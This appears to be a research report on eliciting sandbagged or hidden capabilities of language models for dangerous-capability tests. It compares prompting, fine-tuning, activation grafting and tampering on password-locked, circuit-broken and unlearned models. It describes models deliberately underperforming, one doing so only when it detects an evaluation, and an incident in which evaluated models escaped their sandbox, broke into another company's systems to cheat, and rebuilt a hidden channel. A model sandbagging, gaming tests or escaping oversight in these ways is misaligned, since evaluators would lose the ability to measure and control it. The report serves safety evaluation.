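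Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning and activation steering in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. The team used password-locked models and also built a tougher kind, called circuit-broken models. Circuit breaking is extra training that disrupts the model's internal representations, as well as changing its answers, whenever the password is missing.

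According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on code-writing. Steering failed to recover the ability.

Code was probably harder because a program has to be right token after token, which gives the lock many chances to spoil it, while a multiple-choice question already contains the right answer and the model only has to pick it once. One of Le and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They used rewards to teach a model to underperform when writing free text, and the suppression was spread across the whole answer. On three of the four usable versions, their method could not undo it without damaging the text.

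That method, reference-grafting, was their attempt to find out whether steering deserved its bad result. They locked eleven models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, so that each answered grade-school science questions properly only with the password. They ran each model in both states and took the average difference between its activations as a direction, v. Ordinary steering adds a push along v. Grafting overwrites the model's position along v with the value it has when unlocked, t*:

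h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

Grafting recovered 94–101% of the gap and fine-tuning recovered 90–103%, while adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. An API customer can't graft, because that requires changing the model's activations. They can fine-tune only if the developer sells that service.

In the grafting experiment, the locked state of a model with 1.5 billion weights sat at −28 along the direction and the unlocked state at +68. As the researchers moved the value from one to the other, accuracy stayed at the locked level until roughly 60% of the way and then jumped. Prompts might work by shifting the same internal value, though this is a guess that nobody has checked. If they do, a prompt that gets halfway would score no better than one that does nothing, and a tester who improves prompts step by step would see no sign of getting close.

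Nearly every method failed on a circuit-broken model. Grafting left it slightly worse than before, fine-tuning recovered 19% at most, and a "soft prompt" recovered 2% at most. A soft prompt is a set of input vectors tuned on the model itself. The vectors need not match any real words, so they allow inputs that a customer could not type. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of the original when given the password, so fine-tuning can miss much of what a model can do. This was one set-up, and the researchers note that others have broken circuit breakers with stronger attacks aimed at one input at a time.

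They also tested the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter's team had released, and the result depended heavily on the scoring method. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored the model by which answer letter it preferred. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was only 35% counting just the coherent answers. So multiple-choice questions, which help API testers get round refusals, can also make an elicitation method look more effective than it is.

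### Forgotten biology

At least one prompt, the password, always recovers the hidden ability of a password-locked model. A model that has gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, may have no such prompt.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, forget hazardous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions of the model during each, and added one model from another team, for a total of 65. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the biology counterpart of the WMDP-Chem questions, where guessing scores about 25%. They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five changed only the input, and six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, deleting its least important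 weights or fine-tuning it.

The best unlearning method overall was representation rerouting, which is another name for circuit breaking. The original model scored 0.70 and the rerouted one 0.26, a loss of 0.44. The best input attack brought the score up to 0.28, and the best tampering attack brought it up to 0.66:

input: (0.28 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ 5%

tampering: (0.66 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ 91%

The same sum for the best version from each of the eight methods gives the following.

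| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by input | Recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% | 91% |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% | 102% |
| PullBack and proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% | 85% |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% | 70% |
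| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% | 88% |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 18% | 84% |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 19% |

The last two rows are weak evidence because both methods badly damaged the model's general writing, so the one model that resisted tampering was too damaged for anyone to want to use. In the other six rows, changing the input recovered between 2% and 30% of the loss, and tampering recovered between 70% and 102%. The small percentages are rough because the scores have only two decimals.

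Even the input column probably overstates what an API customer could do. Two of the five input attacks used a model's gradients to choose their wording, and a third used its token probabilities. The other two, an automated rewriting loop and a single hand-written prompt, need only the model's replies. A customer could try a prompt that someone found using gradients on an open model, but it might not work on the model behind the API.

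Some of the fine-tuning used hazardous material, so those results can't show whether it recovered the biology or taught it again. But Che and colleagues also ran a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, which raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A single step on harmless text can hardly have taught the model the answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

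Tampering also took less computation. The researchers counted between 1 and 16 passes through the model for the fine-tuning attacks, and between 630 and 25,600 for the automated searches for a better input.

If a model will only ever run behind an API, its customers can reach only the knowledge that prompts can reach. The 5% is a better measure of that than the 91%, but only if the testers' five input attacks were about as good as any that will ever exist. The researchers checked this assumption with a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning had matched or beaten the best of the five original attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat the institute's attack on 60. So a fine-tuning score is usually a cautious estimate of what future prompts will achieve, but some prompts may exceed it.

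The researchers also tested whether success on WMDP-Bio predicted results on a biology test of the institute's own. For most of the tampering attacks, it was at most a weak predictor. Every model in the main experiment was a version of one 8-billion-weight Llama, and other models may behave differently.

### An audit of five unknown models

In the experiments so far, the researchers, unlike real testers, knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues at the research group FAR.AI and at Anthropic, tested what happens without that knowledge. One team prepared five models. Two, code-named Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were honest, although two had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of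 an answer. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were hiding abilities.

In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried prompts and built probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. An API customer can't build such probes, but the team didn't trust them much and based its verdicts mainly on transcripts and prompts. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models.

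| Model | What it really was | Team's suspicion without training | Team's suspicion with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforming on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team got one of the five right without training and two with it. It told the organisers that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The percentages it gave are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, since winning required at least 90% suspicion for a model that was hiding an ability and at most 50% for an honest one.

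Prompting was what misled the team most in the first phase. The team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising jumps in score. Cedar improved less than some of the honest models did. Honest models also differed in which prompts helped them, so comparing them with the one model the team knew to be honest was misleading. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by 8 percentage points under one prompt, more than half of the 13 points that its trigger would have restored. But an honest model might have improved by as much, and the team couldn't repeat its runs often enough to be sure of any one result.

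Fine-tuning was much better at restoring the ability. After training on one transcript of Claude solving a task, Cedar did better on that task than it did with its trigger. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking puzzles from one demonstration, though the team ran out of time and the organisers discovered this only after the game. By the formula above, that gain is roughly 270% of Oak's hidden ability, so most of it must have come from something other than recovering that ability.

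The same training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and so did the known honest model on a set of reasoning tasks. A jump after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. Removal matters most for a dangerous-capability test, because a tester who wants to know how much a model could help with a weapon needs its best score. Whether sandbagging or a bad prompt caused the earlier low score is a separate question, but an important one for anyone worried about deception.

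Training the models not to refuse requests drove refusals almost to zero but recovered none of the hidden ability in either Cedar or Oak, which suggests that a helpful-only model could still be hiding abilities. Training on one task and testing on another worked for Cedar, whose score on the hacking puzzles rose by 17 points after a science demonstration. It did not work for Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. The team had become less suspicious of Oak because training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking, which they took as a sign of honesty.

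The testers did better in an earlier practice game, where the models were simpler and the honest ones had no odd habits. Using only transcripts and prompts, they caught one of the two hiding models and accused no honest ones. Black-box methods can therefore work against crude underperformance. The two games involved only ten models and one team of testers, so the counts are better read as a demonstration of what can go wrong than as an error rate.

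### Five examples against fine-tuning

A later study, *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), appears to show the opposite. It compared several ways to unlock the locked models that Hofstätter's team had released, which are versions of the open-weight model Mistral. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. "Base" is the raw text predictor, and "instruct" is the version trained to follow instructions.

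| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |

On the password-locked models, prompting worked much better than fine-tuning. Five examples in the prompt brought the instruct version to 51%, while fine-tuning brought it to 21% at best, which is worse than guessing on four-option questions. (These models learned to give wrong answers when the password is missing, so a score below chance means that the lock is still mostly in place.) On the circuit-broken models, the five examples did little better than guessing, and fine-tuning did better than they did. Prefilling, which means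 writing the start of the model's reply, did slightly better than fine-tuning on the base version but failed on the instruct version. Claude Fable 5.1 blocks prefilling.

I would put most of the contradiction down to how little training the fine-tuned models got.

Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main fine-tuning runs, all of them multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for questions of that kind. The four demonstrations also came from MMLU, whereas Le and colleagues describe the released models as locked on WMDP questions, and Greenblatt's team had found that demonstrations from outside the locked subject do little. The five examples in the prompt came from the same MMLU pool but still worked, perhaps because a model can follow a run of correct answers without any change to its weights.

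Another part of the same study supports this reading. There the researchers hid the ability by instructing models to answer wrongly, without changing their weights. Five examples in the prompt brought Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 73% on MMLU. Full fine-tuning on four demonstrations reached only 64% on average, and results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 19 points). With sixteen demonstrations it reached 74% and the standard deviation fell to 2, so prompting no longer had a lead.

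How well the examples worked depended on the model. They raised Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73%, but OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B rose only from 47% to 51% and Llama 3.3 70B from 17% to 20%, while Mistral-24B fell from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning on four demonstrations brought the three models other than Qwen to between 62% and 74%. A tester who had tried the examples on only one model might therefore have concluded that prompting was enough, as with Qwen, or that it was useless, as with Mistral.

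The study mainly examined a white-box method. The researchers recorded the output of each attention head, a component that moves information from one part of the text to another, while the model answered honestly and while it answered wrongly on purpose. They then linked the heads whose outputs rose and fell together. When the model underperformed, heads had fewer links within their own groups. Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered much of the hidden ability on some models and made prompting work better. On Llama 3.3 70B, five examples alone reached 20%, and the same five examples reached 47% with those heads switched off. The extra 27 points came from access to the model's internals.

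### From small locked models to frontier models

The largest model that was hiding an ability in these experiments had 70 billion weights, and many had 8 billion or fewer. Most of the tests asked for a one-letter answer or a short program. The strongest closed models are presumably much larger, reason at length before answering and work through tasks that take hours. Size alone made little difference in the range Le and colleagues tested, where fine-tuning recovered 102% of the gap in their smallest model and 100% in their largest. But even their largest model was far smaller than frontier models.

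The locks are a bigger worry than the models' size. Researchers add them at the end of training with a modest number of examples, so a little more training can probably remove them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on tiny models of 18 million weights, some of which were locked from the start of training. Those needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, although the number was still small. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their models had just practised the hidden skill to a high standard, which may have made it easier to bring out than an ability that a model picked up by accident and never used. Both points suggest that natural hidden abilities will be harder to bring out by fine-tuning than artificial ones.

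These experiments could understate or overstate how well prompting works on ordinary models. Unlearning and circuit breaking are meant to put an ability out of reach, so prompting should recover more than the 5% in the rerouting experiment when a frontier model merely hasn't been given the right prompt. But the plain password locks had no special protection against prompts, so prompting could recover less from a model with a real tendency to hold back. The experiments prove that a prompt-only test can miss nearly all of an ability that a model still has, but they don't show how often this happens in models that nobody has tampered with.

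Fine-tuning a frontier model also requires training data, and for the abilities that matter most, good demonstrations may not exist because no human or weaker model can do the task. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports some progress on maths, graduate-level science and competitive coding. Training under supervisors weaker than the model could reliably restore its performance if it combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* cautions that the tasks were short and had a single step, that the hiding may have been superficial, and that the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment.

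That last condition would be hard to guarantee with a model that recognises tests. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model could perform well wherever it suspects training and keep underperforming elsewhere. The closest example among the locked models is one that Le and colleagues trained with rewards to answer wrongly whenever the text suggested an evaluation. It scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with one, even when the cue's wording was new to it. Grafting recovered 99% of the difference. An API tester could have recovered all of it by removing the cue, but would first have had to guess that the cue was causing the wrong answers.

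## When is prompting enough?

Prompting can fail to reveal most of a hidden ability, but some of the decisions that dangerous-capability tests inform don't depend on knowing everything the model can do. A developer may only need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. A company selling access may only need to know what its customers could do with the model. A newer argument is that today's reasoning models already show nearly all their ability when simply prompted.

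### When the prompts already work

Suppose a developer has promised to act once a model's score reaches a level τ. Call the best score anyone gets through the API S_API, and the best score any method could get S_full. S_API can't exceed S_full, so deeper access can change the decision only when

S_API < τ ≤ S_full

If the threshold is 50% on a set of hacking tasks, a model that scores 55% through the API has already crossed it, and fine-tuning could only raise its score. A model at 45% might cross with a little more elicitation, while one at 2% would need a great deal of hidden ability. Testers who can get deeper access to only a few models would do best to use it on those just under a threshold.

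Prompts and tools are now enough to produce clear positive results in tests of hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into on its own. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than an earlier range, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Testers therefore don't need gradients to conclude that these models can attack a defended network. However, AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, which gave it an advantage over an ordinary customer.

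A positive result sets a minimum for what a developer's safeguards must withstand. It doesn't show how far beyond that they should go, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. The next step also depends on how well the existing safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues argue that a company whose model is dangerous but reliably refuses dangerous requests might sell restricted API access, but should keep the weights to itself and make its safeguards highly reliable before it offers fine-tuning. If the model often complies with dangerous requests, they want stronger safeguards before any release.

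Some positive results also prove less than they seem to. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens an obstacle between a particular person and a particular harm. It cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed multistage laboratory work. More laboratory trials might explain why the two results differ, though deeper access to the model wouldn't.

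### When the attacker has only an API account

Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse by people, testers need to consider only the abilities that people can bring out. The test works if the testers are better at bringing them out than the attackers. If every attacker has only an API account, an ability that no prompt can reach does no harm, and a skilled tester with the same kind of account can look for every ability the attackers could use.

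The argument depends on who the attackers are, and a test should match each of them.

| Who might cause harm | What they can do | A test that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with an ordinary account | Prompt the model with its safeguards on | Prompting through the public API |
| Customer who later finds a jailbreak | Prompt the model with its safeguards defeated | Prompting a helpful-only model with the filters off |
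| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Retrain the model within the provider's rules | Fine-tuning through the same service |
| Thief or insider with the weights | Use any method | Fine-tuning and white-box methods, with a margin for the attacker's extra time |
| The model itself, acting on its own | Use any ability it has | None that is known to be sufficient |

Attackers can reach lower rows of this table after the test is over. Bowen and colleagues note that people keep finding jailbreaks for new models, so a test with the safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the harm a customer could do. Providers can also add features. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues reported that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. Google's published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 had covered only the version with safeguards.

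An attacker who steals a model's weights has full access to it. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that a determined state could steal a frontier model's weights, and others who think this may already have happened. Barnett and Thiergart add that a state might not try to steal a model that is no better than its own staff, but would have more reason to steal one that exceeds human ability or automates attacks on a large scale. A model that can break into Zero Energy unaided is presumably a much more attractive target than the models of 2024.

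An attacker can also switch to an open-weight model. AISI found that these models now trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anyone can fine-tune them and remove their safeguards. In hacking, the limits of API access to a closed model therefore hold an attacker back for only a few months, until an open model catches up.

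The API ceiling is least relevant to what happens inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had been cheating through shared infrastructure weeks earlier. OpenAI patched the immediate holes and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel. None of this involved a customer's account. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that a model acting on its own might use abilities that human testers failed to find, so the best prompt a person can write is the wrong standard for this risk.

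Even attackers who have only API accounts have one advantage over the tester, because each can concentrate on a single target. The security firm Irregular measures cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a run costs $10 and succeeds one time in 20, a success costs $200 on average. At that price per run, a tester who wants ten runs on each of 100 tasks pays $10,000, while an attacker needs only one task to work once.

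### Is there anything left to draw out?

Early testers had to tell a language model to plan, give it tools and make it check its work before it could act as a hacker. Developers now train these habits into models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct result. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that such training might make future models' capabilities easier to elicit, though they called this very uncertain.

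Several results from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that prompting can be enough. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how the researchers entered GPT-5 in three live hacking competitions with hardly any preparation. They pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short request for a full solution, or used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. When ChatGPT's answer failed, showing it the error message was enough to get a working one. GPT-5 finished in roughly the top tenth each time, on new, unpublished puzzles. Extra scaffolding also added little to the performance of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

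*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared AI developers' own polished coding tools with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and with GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result.

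But there is strong evidence that hacking tests were stopping models too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work with Irregular on models released up to November 2025. The newest could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget B added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

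success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

AISI gives the example of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. If that trend continued, the model would reach 55% at 1.25 billion tokens, but that extrapolation would need checking.

Tests with small token budgets miss more of what newer models can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of current frontier models on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model that AISI tested could finish the cyber range The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that performance on its ranges would probably keep rising beyond 100 million tokens.

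METR's and AISI's results are compatible if extra tokens matter more for some kinds of work than others. AISI suggests that they help most when an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score stopped improving within its usual token budget.

An outsider can close this gap without deeper access by paying for more tokens. AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But scaffolds and larger budgets work only through the model's inputs, so none of these studies shows how much fine-tuning would add. A model's scores would level off in the same way whether it had no further ability or had one that no prompt could bring out. Further training clearly still helped one frontier model in 2026, when AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview that solved Cooling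 Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer did that training, and an outside tester's fine-tuning would probably help much less.

The case for reinforcement learning is also stronger in some subjects than in others. CSIS observes that AI training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. A model that has practised hacking against automatic checks will probably use the skill when asked. It may have learned much of its laboratory biology by reading, with less practice in applying it, and refusal training then discourages it from using the dangerous parts. GPT-5's contest results are therefore weak evidence that a plain prompt would show what it can do in biology.

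### What a helpful-only model adds

Using a helpful-only model with its filters off removes the most obvious obstacles, even though the tester still only sends prompts and reads replies. In the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks, the model refused 25, and nobody knew how many of those it would have solved. A helpful-only version attempts all 25. If it solves 10, the tester can record 10 successes and 15 failures instead of guessing.

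Testing a helpful-only version also deals with most of the problem of future jailbreaks. A jailbreak doesn't add capabilities to the model, so the helpful-only score is a fair estimate of what an equally skilled attacker could get with even a perfect jailbreak. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place, possibly because they had little access to any other version. AISI's tests of Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled are a clear improvement.

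Testers have to trust that the helpful-only model is a good one. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train for refusal and other goals at the same time, so a separate model from before the safety training may not exist, and the company then has to build a helpful-only model specially. They also criticise Anthropic's older label "low-refusal", which came without a figure for how often the model refused. Testers could check whether the helpful-only model has lost capability by running it and the public model on harmless tasks. If the helpful-only model does worse, its score on dangerous tasks is probably too low as well.

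Even a good helpful-only model can hide abilities, as the two sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game did, and knowledge that survives unlearning may need fine-tuning to bring it out. A poor scaffold or a small token budget can still lead testers to underestimate the model. In the example above, the other 30 wrong answers are still as ambiguous as before.

Other kinds of information can give evaluators some help with these cases. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on the model's scores and reasoning traces, and on statements from OpenAI about elicitation and training pressures. The statements are harder to use than the traces because the evaluator must trust the company it is checking.

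### How far outsiders have got in hacking competitions

Outsiders have taken prompting and tool-building furthest in hacking. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, each puzzle hides a short string of text called a flag, and a team proves it has solved the puzzle by finding the flag.

Palisade's first contest, in March 2025, set 20 puzzles chosen so that its in-house agent would solve about half. On the day, that agent solved 14, while four of the seven AI entries solved 19. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, the paper on these contests, presents this as a success for open competition, but the evidence is mixed. One of the four was Palisade's own entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a suitable prompt. Of the others, one team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another had spent 17, but the puzzles were too easy to show whether the extra time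 had produced a better agent.

The second contest, with 62 puzzles, is better evidence. The 500-hour agent solved 20 of them, and Palisade's best entry solved 5. About two-thirds of the puzzles involved connecting to other machines, which Palisade's tools weren't built to do. Someone who had seen only Palisade's entries would have thought AI agents could solve a quarter as many puzzles as one outside team's agent did.

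However, the crowd was small. Palisade invited nine security startups and none accepted, though a different startup and several individuals volunteered. Only one outside team entered the second contest. The headline rankings also count every team that registered. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, the best agent was only in the top 13% in the first contest and the top 21% in the second.

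| Contest | Date | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | March 2025 | 19 of 20 puzzles, 20th of 403 teams |
| Cyber Apocalypse | March 2025 | 20 of 62 puzzles, 859th of 8,129 teams |
| ASIS CTF qualifiers | 2025 | GPT-5 placed 25th of 368 |
| CorCTF | 2025 | GPT-5 placed 49th of 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifiers | 2025 | GPT-5 placed 43rd of 518 |
| NeuroGrid | November 2025 | 32 of 36 puzzles, by people working with AI |
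| Codegate final | July 2026 | 18th in the general division |

When AI-assisted and human-only teams competed on the same puzzles at NeuroGrid, the AI-assisted teams solved them at 3.2 times the rate across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026). The only team to finish all 36 was human. At Codegate, a contest in Seoul, an AI entrant placed 18th, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). That is a poor result for mid-2026, and it shows that one team's set-up can fall well short of what the best models do elsewhere.

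By 2026, contest rankings had become harder to interpret. Pogorelec reports that AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at that year's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, run by the training company Hack The Box. The agents held 2.7% of the accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Teams that were already strong had started using agents, and Hack The Box doesn't attribute their success to AI. A ranking of mixed teams measures people and software together, so it can't isolate the model's own ability.

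### Why biology has no equivalent

Open contests work for hacking because organisers can invent harmless puzzles that need real hacking skills. Contestants can test their agents many times on old puzzles, publish the prompts that worked and copy each other's tools. In a contest on dangerous biology, filters and account bans would quickly stop contestants from practising, and the best prompt would be a working jailbreak for weapons advice, which nobody should publish.

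Scoring would be difficult too. A computer can check a hacking flag instantly and safely, but a laboratory protocol needs an expert reader, and the surest check is to carry it out. An agent has no quick way to check its own work on a protocol either, so the larger token budgets that revealed so much in hacking would probably reveal less.

Safer questions, such as multiple-choice chemistry or protocols for harmless organisms, would leave out the steps that make dangerous work difficult, which are also the steps models refuse to discuss.

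Some biological abilities don't come from prompting a general model. CSIS describes researchers who used specially trained genome models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They had nearly 300 of the designs made and tested, and 16 worked. The project required expert staff, fine-tuned models, computer filtering and extensive laboratory screening, so a prompting contest could not have shown that the method works, even with thousands of contestants.

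### What an API-only contest can conclude

When a team succeeds in an API-only contest, the organisers learn that the model can do the task with that team's tools and budget while the public safeguards are on. This is useful because real attackers could do the same. If a team succeeds after 17 hours of preparation, the organisers also learn that the ability takes little time to reach. Contests can separate the model's contribution from the people's only if they require agents to work alone and record every action.

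The spread of results gives a hint about how much the teams missed. Suppose one team solves 20 puzzles and another, using the same model, solves 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its successes were a random sample of everything the model can do through the API, its 15 would be about 60% of the total:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

Between them the teams solved 23, so they would have missed about two. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. In a contest this estimate will usually be too low, because both teams solve the easy puzzles and run into the same filters. It also leaves out abilities that prompts and tools can't reach, such as those that need fine-tuning.

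Contests are poor at tracking change from year to year, since the puzzles, teams and tools all change at once. A contracted evaluator with a fixed set of tasks tracks it better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If every team fails a puzzle, what the organisers can conclude depends on whether they recorded the model version, token budgets, number of refusals and any switches to a fallback model. With those records, they can at least rule out a blocked account or a run that ended too soon. If 30 teams have each used 50 million tokens on a hacking puzzle and all failed, that is fair evidence that an ordinary customer would fail too, at least for the next few months. But neither those failures nor any number of refusals in biology would show what the model could do for someone who fine-tuned it.

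## Can outsiders fine-tune closed models through a commercial service?

Outsiders can fine-tune some closed models through services that several companies sell. The customer submits training data, the company trains a version of the model on it, and the customer uses that version through an API without access to the weights. This is the obvious next step for a tester who suspects that prompting has missed a capability. In late 2026, though, most of the models on offer are old or small, OpenAI is closing its service, and providers screen out the training data that a dangerous-capability test would need most.

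### From training file to tuned model

The usual kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts paired with good answers. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the steps on Foundry, a cloud platform that offers OpenAI's models among others. The customer uploads a text file of examples, with one conversation per line. Foundry checks the format and won't start a job if the file has fewer than ten examples or is 512 MB or larger. The customer then picks a base model and can adjust three main settings: how many times training goes through the file, how many examples go into each update, and how big each update is. The job waits in a queue, then runs for minutes or hours.

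Providers also screen the contents of the training file, but it is hard to tell from outside how strict they are. One customer complained on OpenAI's user forum that a job on a set of maths problems had failed on policy grounds. If so, the screen sometimes blocks harmless data, though one complaint is weak evidence.

Training makes the answers in the file more probable. The loss for each answer is the negative of its log-probability. The provider works out how each weight affects this loss and adjusts the model to lower it. Microsoft and Google don't change all the weights for each customer. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

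W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. The provider can keep one copy of the base model and add each customer's adapter to it.

Foundry saves a usable version of the model after each pass through the training file. If a customer pauses a job on an OpenAI model, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it releases the version trained so far, and it presumably does the same for finished jobs. The customer can then deploy the model and prompt it like any other.

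Customers can't see the weights or gradients, or replace the loss function. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, they can set the number of passes over the training data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the size of the updates. A tester who suspected sandbagging might want a loss function that penalized the model for answering differently when a question looks like a test, but couldn't supply one.

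### Training with a grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or another model that scores replies. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a cycle in which the platform samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on them and nudges the model towards the answers with higher scores. In its simplest form, the update follows this gradient, where r(y) is the score of answer y:

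∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) × ∇log P(y | x)]

If every sampled answer scores zero, the right-hand side is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose a tester has 500 prompts and the platform samples eight answers to each, which makes 4,000 answers per pass. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will produce about four successes to learn from, while one that succeeds once in 100,000 will probably produce none. Greenblatt and colleagues had this problem with their locked maths models, which rarely produced a right answer to reward.

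One remedy is to start with some demonstrations. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which customers can tune a model on examples first and then continue with a grader. Research on training with weak supervision used the same combination to restore underperforming models.

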